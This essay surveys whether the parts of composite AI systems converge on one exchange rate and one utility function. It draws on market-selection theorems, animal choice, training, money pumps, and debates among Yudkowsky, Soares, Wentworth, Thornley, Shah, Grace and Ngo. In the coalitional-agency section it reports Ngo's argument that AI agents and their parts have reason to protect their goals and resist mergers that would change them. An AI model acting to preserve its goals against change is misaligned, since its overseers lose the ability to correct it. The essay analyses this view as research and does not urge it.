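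The number of these decisions doesn't show how much money either agent was willing to give up. Suppose the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10, at a total cost of $300. Cutting the discounts to 20 and tripling the refunds would raise the cost to $340. Cash could therefore have been stricter about discounts without protecting profit any better.

The shop became profitable in the second phase, but the chief executive, Cash, may not have been the reason. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic concluded that they had the same blind spots. Cash was also careless with figures. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

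Project Vend is the only one of these cases that consists of software parts under one operator, but it provides the least evidence about losses from divergent rates. The design itself was the obstacle to trade, because Claudius had to ask for permission and could not buy it. To measure the two agents' exchange rates, Anthropic would have needed to show each one the same customer requests separately and record the largest loss of profit it would accept.

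## Whether competition, evolution and training push toward one rate

Waste can disappear without anyone measuring exchange rates. If one of two similar shops wastes less, it will tend to grow and the other to shrink, even if neither owner knows why. The same could happen to AI systems, because customers, developers and training procedures tend to keep what performs well and drop what doesn't. According to this selection argument, waste can disappear even if the parts of a system never bargain with each other or notice it.

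Economists first used the argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that firms which happen to act like profit maximisers prosper and expand, while the others lose resources. But Armen Alchian had already pointed out in 1950 that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors (Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). Selection also works only on designs that somebody has tried. If every AI product divides its tokens badly, the least bad will win, and its parts may still have very different exchange rates.

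### Which traders survive

The most precise results about selection concern traders who bet on uncertain events. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among traders who discount the future equally and choose how much to save, those with accurate forecasts prosper and the others are driven out of the market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any Pareto-efficient allocation, which covers complete markets, where people can trade every risk separately.

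For events whose odds stay the same from day to day, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give each trader a survival index:

log(discount factor) − forecasting error

If the true chance of rain is *q* and a trader's forecast is *p*, the forecasting error is

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

This is zero for a correct forecast. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's ends up with almost no share of consumption. As long as the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, attitudes to risk make no difference.

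Suppose it rains on 60% of days, and Alice and Bob still put the chance at 0.8 and 0.4. Alice's error is 0.105 and Bob's is 0.081, so if they are equally patient, Bob eventually owns almost everything. But if Alice has a discount factor of 0.98 and Bob has one of 0.95, their indices are −0.125 and −0.132, so Alice eventually owns almost everything despite her worse forecasts.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor, and can buy two kinds of ticket, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Each divides their investment between the two in proportion to the probabilities they forecast. A rainy day therefore multiplies Alice's wealth relative to Bob's by 0.8/0.4, the same factor by which rain changed the weights in Critch's efficient agreement.

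The price of a rain ticket is the average of the two forecasts, weighted by wealth. If Alice and Bob start out equally rich, the price starts at $0.60, which is exactly right. As Bob, the better forecaster, gets richer, the price falls towards $0.40 and becomes less accurate. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes how a market that selects the most accurate trader loses the benefit of opposite biases cancelling out.

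These theorems support the prediction about capable AI less than they might seem to. In a complete market, trade has already given everyone the same exchange rate between a dollar on a rainy day and a dollar on a dry one, and selection only determines whose forecasts and patience shape that rate. The theorems also give no reason to expect goals to converge. Blume and Easley's 2008 model has a single good, so we cannot use it to predict whether Alice's taste for peppers or Bob's for mushrooms would survive.

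Selection works against at least one kind of trader who does not maximise expected utility, the kind who considers a range of probabilities and judges each investment by the worst of them. Blume and Easley report a 2008 result by Condie on competition between these traders and expected-utility maximisers with correct forecasts. If the economy's total wealth is uncertain, the cautious traders vanish, provided the truth lies well inside their range. If it is certain, they can survive but have no lasting effect on prices.

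### When nobody can take the other side of a bet

An accurate trader can profit from another trader's mistake only if the market offers a suitable bet. *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) shows that traders with different beliefs can make the same trades when there are too few kinds of asset.

Suppose a software patch may work, fail harmlessly or crash the program, but the parts of a system can only bet on whether it works. One part puts the chances of these three outcomes at 50%, 40% and 10%, and another at 50%, 10% and 40%. If their budgets don't depend on which kind of failure occurs, both will pay the same for the bet, and neither will lose money for being wrong about crashes. They may still disagree widely about how many tokens to spend on preventing a crash.

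Coury and Sciubba prove that a trader who survives in such a market need not have beliefs that approach the truth. In some cases, a trader with wrong beliefs survives and influences prices despite being less patient than an accurate trader. Blume and Easley describe how mistaken traders can even win. If optimists bid up the price of an asset, accurate traders may sensibly decide to save less, and their share of the wealth then shrinks.

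Markets inside AI systems are usually incomplete in this sense. In the market that Gemp and colleagues simulated, translators earned money by selling texts and could not bet on everything that might affect the work. Competition in such a market can correct a forecast only if the forecast affects somebody's income.

Even in a complete market, selection can favour a trader with inaccurate beliefs when other assumptions fail. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) found that if investors' preferences differ even slightly, one whose beliefs remain far from the truth can dominate. Borovička obtained similar results in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (2020) for investors whose dislike of risk is separate from their willingness to shift spending over time.

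### Animals whose choices go in circles

An animal that wastes food should leave fewer offspring, but inconsistent choices are not always wasteful, so natural selection need not remove them. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) show that an animal which gains food at the highest possible rate may choose A over B, B over C and C over A. This can happen because some foods take longer to handle than others, and while the animal is handling one, an option may disappear or a better one may return.

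A simplified example shows how. Suppose a bird has no other food nearby and can eat only one item at a time:

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 1 |

If the bird can choose between A and B, it should start with A, because B will still be there afterwards. If the choice is between B and C or between A and C, it can eat only one before the other disappears, so it should choose B over C and C over A.

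An extra option can change which of two others is better, for similar reasons. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the example of a developer who renovates one house at a time. House B may be a better purchase than house A when only those two are for sale, but house A may be better when house C is also for sale.

The bird's choices are circular only if we leave out what happens next. It is choosing between "A and then B" and "B alone", and it maximises a single quantity, energy. The model therefore doesn't show that selection favours parts with conflicting exchange rates. It does show that we can't infer waste from a list of choices alone, since a bird that followed any fixed ranking of the three foods would get less energy from at least one of the pairs.

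Other animals do lose food through their choices, at least in the laboratory. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, let starlings choose between options that delivered food after a delay. The birds strongly preferred an option that gave food less often but signalled straight away whether it was coming, although they could not use the information. In the wild, this preference could help, because a predator that knows its prey will escape can give up the chase.

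Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, argue that several rules may work well where they evolved but perform very differently in a new environment. Selection can also produce consistent choices. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male fruit flies ranked different lines of females without cycles, and that their choices helped them have more offspring.

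### Training parts together or separately

Training can act on a system's exchange rates more directly than competition does. Suppose two parts share a fixed amount of compute, and training adjusts the split to increase a single reward. Each training step moves some compute to the part where it raises the reward more, and if returns diminish, the split moves toward the best one. Training a system end to end, with all its parts adjusted together for the same reward, therefore pushes it toward the equal-gain condition.

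Training pushes the parts toward one rate only for what the reward measures and on the tasks used in training. If the reward doesn't account for the resources test runs use, training won't push the parts to run them sparingly. If the training tasks never include intermittent faults, the system may not learn how much a test run is worth when such a fault appears. Training also can't change a split that the developer has fixed in the code.

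Parts trained separately can each be efficient and still have different rates. Suppose one company trains a model with a reward that deducts a point for every 1,000 tokens, and another company trains a model with a reward that deducts a point for every 4,000. Each model learns to stop when more tokens would add fewer points than they deduct. At that point, another 1,000 tokens would add about one point to the first model's work but only a quarter of a point to the second's.

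If a developer puts both models into one system, and the points measure the same thing, moving 1,000 tokens from the second model to the first gains about 0.75 points. Neither company could have discovered this in training, because neither trained the combination. The developer can correct the split by trying different token limits, or by training the two models together if both companies allow it.

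### Systematic and random errors

Training on one reward may still leave a model that pursues it unreliably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of models' error is systematic and how much is random. They generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

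The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. Long attempts also had a larger random share than short attempts at the same task, although they were about as successful, so the fact that hard tasks take longer does not fully explain the pattern.

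Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The random share of their errors fell with size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest, though this last trend was noisy. The random share can rise even as a model becomes less erratic, if bias² falls by a larger proportion than variance. For example, if bias² falls from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, the random share rises from 40% to 67%.

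In a further experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a steady path there.

These results concern random variation, not a lasting disagreement between parts. If a pipeline gave its testing phase too few tokens on every run, and so failed the same tests each time, Hägele and colleagues' method would count the error as bias. But if a model's choices vary from run to run, the rate at which it trades tokens for test runs may vary too. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more consistently, which is compatible with this because their questions required only one short answer.

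Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a long task unless something corrects it. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. Once an agent has deleted a file, it cannot average that action with others, although it may be able to check its plan before acting.

They also argue that almost none of the systems that could generate text or actions optimise a fixed objective. This argument is less persuasive because training does not pick a system at random, and because a system can come very close to optimising an objective without doing so exactly.

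### Smaller gaps, weaker pressure

Selection pressure toward a single rate weakens as exchange rates converge. In the square-root example, a twofold gap in marginal gains reduced output by 5%, but a 10% gap reduced it by only 0.08%. If output also varies by about 10% from task to task for unrelated reasons, a developer comparing two systems could detect the 5% loss by running each on about 30 tasks, but would need more than 100,000 to detect the 0.08% loss.

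Markets remove small errors slowly for the same reason. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies traders whose forecasts are wrong by a small amount ε. Against a competitor who knows the true odds, such a trader can expect to keep more than half the wealth for a time roughly proportional to 1/ε². If the true chance of an event is 50%, a trader who estimates 60% typically loses half their relative wealth every 34 rounds, while one who estimates 51% takes about 3,500 rounds to lose as much.

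Small errors last even longer if the competitor also has to learn the odds. Easley and colleagues estimate that the time grows with 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴, depending on how quickly the competitor learns. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* calls the process "excessively slow" even for investors who differ only in their beliefs.

End-to-end training can correct smaller gaps than a contest between finished systems can, because it estimates which way to move the split and pushes in proportion to the gap, not to its square. Random variation between training examples can still hide a very small push.

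### Inefficiency that pays for itself

Selection acts on a system's total performance, so a system with unequal rates can win if those rates come with some other advantage, such as speed. In the square-root example, splitting 100 units of compute equally produces as much as splitting 90 units perfectly, so the equal split does better if calculating the perfect one takes more than 10 units.

Dutta and Radner showed in 1999, according to Blume and Easley, that a firm which maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out so much that a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that keep more money in reserve have a chance of surviving indefinitely, so after a long time almost all the surviving firms may be ones that did not maximise profit. Similarly, a subagent with unused tokens may look wasteful until an unusually difficult task requires them.

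Easley and colleagues found a similar conflict between fast learning and robustness. One kind of trader starts with a list of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each. If the correct model is on the list, this trader beats cautious learners that don't assume it is there, but if every model on the list is even slightly wrong, the cautious learners eventually take nearly all the wealth. The first trader can also be slow to recover when the world changes, because it has almost ruled out the model that has just become correct.

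Easley and colleagues address such changes by adding a small amount, 1/*t*² in round *t*, to every model's weight after each update. This keeps unlikely models available, and the total loss it causes stays limited however long the world remains the same. A composite system could have a similar reason to keep a small budget for a part whose forecasts currently look poor.

### Does an inconsistent agent have a reason to change?

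Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, treats the pressure towards consistent values as a force whose strength we don't know. An agent may make its own values more consistent, its makers or its training may do so, or consistent competitors may have an advantage over it. Grace expects the new values to resemble the original ones. An agent that is indifferent to trading blue balls for a red one at any rate from ten to fifteen is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to acquire some exotic new goal.

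Grace was answering Rohin Shah, who had argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so consistency alone predicts nothing. Grace replies that what happens inside an agent matters too, and gives the example of two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other choose. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second couple to resolve their conflict eventually and drive off. The committee that refuses to buy or sell test runs is much like the second couple.

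The pressure toward one rate cannot be overwhelming, because people still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. Grace adds that this is weak evidence about AI, since designers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution far longer.

Grace also doubts that an inconsistent agent must have a reason, by its own standards, to change. Suppose an agent values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. It buys an apple for $2, sells it for $1, and ends up a dollar poorer. It prefers more money to less, so it has lost something. But each trade was fair by one of its valuations, and together those valuations imply that it is no worse off. They give the agent no basis for deciding which judgment to give up.

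This puzzle is less serious for a composite system whose parts are each consistent. A and B disagree about the value of a test run, but each can recognise a missed swap as a loss by its own standard. The system's owner may also have a consistent standard. In another of Grace's examples, you would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. You then have a reason to change the AI, even if it has no reason to change itself.

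## From one exchange rate to one utility function: the forecasts

Suppose trade or training has given every part of a system the same exchange rate between tokens and test runs. The prediction that the system will become a single expected-utility maximiser depends on several further premises:

1. The parts value the resources, or what the resources can achieve.
2. They can find the trades and agreements that would benefit them.
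3. They can agree on how to divide the gains, and can enforce the agreement.
4. The agreement gives each part's goals a lasting weight.
5. The result is stable, so nobody later has both a reason and the means to undo it.

If all of this is true and the parts share the same forecasts, the system will behave like one agent that maximises a weighted sum of the parts' utilities. A common exchange rate requires much less, because parts that value the resources can reach one through small swaps. A system can also avoid waste without fixed weights, as Critch's robot does when its owners' influence depends on their forecasts.

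### Why one price does not mean one goal

A hospital and a brewery may both pay ten cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Each stops buying when ten cents spent on something else would do more for its goal, which is patient care for the hospital and profit for the brewery. They then have the same exchange rate between electricity and money, but their goals are still different.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a hospital administrator who puts a consistent dollar price on saving a life without caring about money at all. The price reflects opportunity cost, or what each dollar could have achieved elsewhere. Similarly, a common price for compute inside an AI system shows what each part gives up by using compute, but not what it uses the compute for.

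A one-sided transfer can show whether two parts with the same exchange rate also share a goal. Suppose A is looking for a fault, B is writing documentation, and both value a test run at 20,000 tokens. Someone offers A an extra run if B gives up 1,000 tokens. If both parts care only about the finished product and have already divided their tokens well, B should agree, because the run adds as much to the product as 20,000 tokens would. If B cares only about the documentation, it should refuse. In either case, B would accept the same swaps of runs for tokens.

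### Parts that take every certain gain

Yudkowsky and Soares expect sufficiently capable systems to meet the remaining conditions. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares suggests a test for whether capable parts would take a sure gain. He asks whether everyone in a market could find some way to end up richer if they were all as clever as you and badly wanted more goods. If they could, he expects them to find it, even if they have to set up a way to trade outside the official prices.

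This argument is powerful because it doesn't depend on any particular kind of contract. But Alice and Bob could agree on how to divide each gain separately, without giving their goals lasting weights. To get from separate deals to one utility function, we need a reason for them to combine the deals.

Alice and Bob have such a reason if they can see several deals coming. Suppose that on each of two days, they can choose a deal worth 6 to each of them, or one worth 10 to whichever one they choose and 4 to the other. If they insist on equal gains every day, each ends up with 12. If they take turns getting the larger share, each ends up with 14. By taking turns, they choose the larger total every day, just as an agent that gave equal weight to both would. However, whoever gets 4 on the first day must trust the other to keep the bargain on the second. If neither knows there will be a second day,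 they may reasonably choose 6 each.

Yudkowsky concedes that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but he argues that humans may be unable to detect the inconsistencies that remain in a powerful machine intelligence. This answers an obvious objection to the forecast, but it also makes the forecast harder to test. If we find no inconsistency in a system, it may have one utility function, or we may just not know which questions to ask.

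According to *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth came to the subject by asking what utility function the world's financial markets have. He first answered that they have none. Competition gives every system that controls valuable resources a strong reason not to let others drain them, but he saw no equally strong reason for such a system to take every certain gain. He thought that agents lose the ability to do so as soon as they combine, and that even the individual traders were probably better described as small markets than as agents.

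Soares's argument changed Wentworth's mind about committees, but at the end of the dialogue Wentworth still bets that most humans are better described as systems nobody can drain of resources than as agents. This matters to him because he wants to learn what humans value, which requires a theory of how people actually choose. Soares is more interested in what very capable AI will do, so the two could both be right about different systems.

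### Does avoiding loss require expected utility?

Thornley's objection to the usual argument rests partly on what the theorems about expected utility actually prove. The best-known one, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, starts from four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- *Completeness:* the agent ranks any two options or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity:* if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
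- *Independence:* its preference between two gambles doesn't change if we mix both with the same chance of some third prize.
- *Continuity:* if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, but not when the risk is too large.

An agent that satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms behaves as though it maximises expected utility. Thornley points out that the theorem doesn't show that an agent will lose anything by violating one of them. Yudkowsky calls Wald's complete class theorem the real argument for expected utility, but Thornley objects that it assumes completeness and transitivity.

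In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson tries to supply the missing step. In his opening example, a university dean has three contracts, for a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 and an assistant professor at $6,000. You prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The dean offers you three switches in turn for $20 each, and after accepting them all you have the contract you started with and $60 less.

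If you see the whole sequence coming, you can stop partway. Gustafsson therefore reorders the offers, and we can adapt his version to the same contracts. You already have the full professorship. The dean first offers to end the discussion if you pay him $20. If you refuse, he will offer to swap your contract for the associate professorship. If you refuse that too, he will offer the assistant professorship. You could keep the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers. But you know that you would accept the last one, because you prefer the assistant professorship to the full one. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and you would choose associate. That makes the first offer a choice between paying $20 to stay a full professor and becoming an associate professor, and you prefer to pay.

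A system whose parts vote by majority can fall into this trap even if every part has consistent preferences. Suppose three parts rank the contracts as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | full | associate | assistant |
| Part 2 | associate | assistant | full |
| Part 3 | assistant | full | associate |

Two of the three parts prefer a full professorship to an associate one, two prefer associate to assistant, and two prefer assistant to full. If they can foresee the later votes, parts 1 and 3 will vote to pay the $20, although all three would rather keep the full professorship without paying. They could avoid the loss by binding themselves to refuse every offer. Company boards also vote by majority but rarely seem to lose money this way, probably in part because few outsiders both know every member's ranking and control the order of the votes.

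Completeness is the hardest condition for Gustafsson to defend, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid money pumps by following a policy such as the Caprice Rule. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions rely on completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with such gaps.

Gustafsson himself finds only an argument that is almost a money pump for continuity. Suppose a subagent treats any risk of deleting a user's files as unacceptable. It might spend 1,000 tokens to remove a 1% risk, and just as many to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be extravagant, but it isn't a certain loss. The subagent has no finite exchange rate between tokens and this risk, because no number of tokens would persuade it to accept more risk.

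The dispute over independence is more active. Many people would choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that leaves you with nothing half the time. In Yudkowsky's version, a switch determines which option you get if you win the toss. You pay a penny before the toss to set it to the $5 million gamble. If you win, you pay another penny to set it back to the certain million.

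*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay from March 2026, argues that agents can give up independence without becoming irrational or exploitable, and that the agents most satisfied with how they decide may be ones that violate it. One defence is that an agent can judge a whole plan at the start and keep to it, so it would have no reason to pay the second penny. Gustafsson rejects this defence, but keeping to a plan may be easier in software, where a designer can remove the switch after the first decision.

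Gustafsson's conclusions are about what rationality requires, which isn't enough to support a forecast. An outsider can exploit an inconsistency only if they know about it and have something suitable to trade. They may also find it easier to lie to the system, and having a utility function doesn't prevent that. Making a system consistent also takes effort that developers could spend on making it better at its work. This suggests that developers will remove the inconsistencies that cause problems in practice and leave many others alone.

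### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Shah's objection would apply even if Gustafsson were right about every condition. For any system, we can define a utility function that gives 1 point for whatever the system actually does in each situation, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 for anything else. The system maximises this function, even if it only twitches on the ground. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is directed at a goal. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed.

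The same trick works for a committee that refuses to buy or sell test runs, if refusing is worth 1 point. It is also easy to find less artificial scores that rise whenever a committee moves. *Why Subagents?* describes a method that arranges the options in a line so that every move the committee would make goes forward. Pepperoni pizza might get position 1 and mushroom position 2, but the reverse would work just as well, because the committee never swaps one for the other. The scores therefore fit the committee's moves but don't show which pizza it would choose if it had to rank them.

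Anyone making a forecast about composite systems therefore has to say what the utility function covers. If it covers only finished programs and leftover tokens, a system that keeps changing its exchange rate is probably wasting something. But almost any sequence of trades could maximize a utility function that also covers the exact order of every trade.

Such an explanation can be wrong about the system's actual motives, as another of Grace's examples shows. Suppose an assistant buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. You now pay $6, a dollar more than at first, and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant's motives are to get you a good membership and save you money, it has a reason to correct its behaviour, even though an observer could explain the purchases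 by supposing that it likes this exact sequence. Grace also expects such corrections to make a system pursue its goals more forcefully, because conflicting motives hold it back, just as two people who keep taking the wheel from each other travel less far than either would alone.

Yudkowsky replies to Shah that in most training environments, a system's score depends on what happens later, so strategies that run in circles score poorly. This is a good reason to expect goals about outcomes, but it depends on how developers train AI, not on the mathematics of expected utility. Shah thinks developers probably will build goal-directed agents, and objects only to treating a theorem as the evidence for that forecast.

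Training a model to be consistent would not determine its goals either. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalties for inconsistency in language models' probabilities, preferences and choices under uncertainty. Each penalty is zero when some objective could explain the model's behaviour, no matter which objective it is. If a developer applied the penalties to A and B separately, A could keep valuing a test run at 40,000 tokens and B at 10,000 without either incurring a penalty. Applying the penalties to the whole system's choices would push it towards a single rate, but the system could avoid them by adopting A's goals, B's goals or some mixture.

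### Coalitions that keep their members' goals

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, expects capable agents to remain coalitions of parts that both cooperate and compete. *Coalitional agency* starts with the opposite possibility, that AIs' goals become more systematic as the AIs become more intelligent, until each AI maximises one simple thing. Ngo argues that this may not happen because both humans and the AIs themselves may try to prevent it. An agent with almost any goals has reason to protect them, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. A part likewise has reason to resist a merger that would dilute its goals.

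Ngo also doubts that a weighted sum is an attractive way to merge. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and it costs the same to supply either of them. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities will give all the cake to whoever has the greater weight. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care how the cake is divided, so the slightest outside incentive could determine the split. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake, but the loser would have a strong reason to leave. The merged agent also couldn't prefer the coin toss to giving the cake to either of them outright, since doing so would violate the independence axiom.

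A defender of the weighted sum can reply that circumstances will often break the tie. If it is sometimes cheaper to make cake for Alice and sometimes for Bob, an agent that always makes the cheaper one will produce more cake, and both can expect to gain. Ngo answers that Alice and Bob would each have a reason to misstate the costs while bargaining, and that anyone who learned they would get no more cake would want to leave.

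Ngo therefore expects parts to agree on procedures that each part does best by following honestly. The simplest is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. For larger systems, Ngo suggests prediction markets for forecasts, auctions for control over actions and votes for choosing between goals. A procedure can also handle decisions that nobody foresaw, which a contract listing particular outcomes can't. Ngo describes these ideas as tentative. One objection is that any procedure that doesn't match some weighted sum will usually leave a gain unclaimed, as Alice and Bob did when they insisted on 6 each. Whether parts would claim that gain depends on whether they can trust each other enough.

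Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every part would benefit from combining. They describe a part by the probability it gives to each outcome, and treat a high probability as a sign that the part favours the outcome. A part's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of that probability, because training rewards language models for the log-probability they give to text. To combine the parts, they take each outcome, raise each part's probability to the power of that part's weight and multiply the results together, then rescale so that the combined probabilities add up to 1. A part benefits if its average utility is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

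We can see how this works with two equally weighted parts that share a favourite outcome:

| Outcome | Part 1 | Part 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 70% | 95.3% |
| Y | 29.9% | 0.1% | 2.35% |
| Z | 0.1% | 29.9% | 2.35% |

Each part's average utility rises from −0.62 to −0.53. Each accepts a slightly higher probability of the outcome it likes least in return for a much higher probability of its favourite. If we averaged the probabilities instead, X would stay at 70%, the other two outcomes would get 15% each, and each part's average utility would fall to −1.47. Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging can never benefit some parts without harming others.

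They also prove that two parts that disagree cannot both benefit when only two outcomes are possible. If one part gives X a 60% chance and the other gives it 80%, combining them with equal weights gives about 71%, and the first part benefits while the second loses. With three or more outcomes, every part can benefit, but for some sets of parts no choice of weights achieves this. A part can also benefit from joining a larger system while one of its own subparts loses.

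Two parts that share only a second choice can both do worse by combining. Suppose each part in the table instead put 29.9% on X and 70% on its own favourite, Y or Z. The combination would put 85% on X, and each part's average utility would fall from −0.62 to −1.57. This is evidence that some parts won't merge willingly, but only if each could otherwise have its own way. Lee and colleagues compare the combination with what each part would get if its own probabilities governed the outcome. Parts that share a budget and can veto each other's plans don't have that alternative, and might prefer X to a deadlock.

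The framework falls between Ngo's coalitions and the single maximiser. The combined system gives each outcome one score, a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, but doesn't always choose the outcome with the highest score. In the table it chooses X about 95% of the time, whereas a strict maximiser would choose it every time. Lee and colleagues present their results as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have identified such parts inside any particular model.

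### What each view predicts

A common exchange rate for compute would fit all of these views, so a test has to measure other behaviour. A tester could tell a system about two offers in advance, where each alone would hurt one part but accepting both would benefit every part. The tester could also move tokens from one part's budget to another's. An agent with one fixed score over outcomes would make the same choices as before, because it could move the tokens back.

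| View | Response to the two offers | Choices after tokens move between parts |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | accepts both and shares the gain | stay the same |
| Wentworth's original view | refuses both | change with the parts' wealth |
| Wentworth and Lorell | accepts both if a contract covers them | stay the same wherever the contract applies |
| Thornley | can accept both while keeping gaps in its preferences | could stay the same or change |
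| Ngo | accepts both if the parts trust the procedure | change if tokens affect votes or bids |

Thornley's view also allows fresh copies of a system to choose differently between two options with a preferential gap between them, even after one option is slightly improved. Copies of a single maximiser would not do this. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect such gaps to disappear as the system's parts became more capable, at least where closing them brought a guaranteed gain.

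Shah's objection does not support any one row of the table over the others, because consistency alone does not determine what a system wants. To predict its choices, we would also need to know whether training gave the parts goals about outcomes, such as a working program, or only habits, such as always running the same number of tests. A part with only habits might leave valuable tokens unused, however capable it was, because it would not value the outcomes they could help produce.
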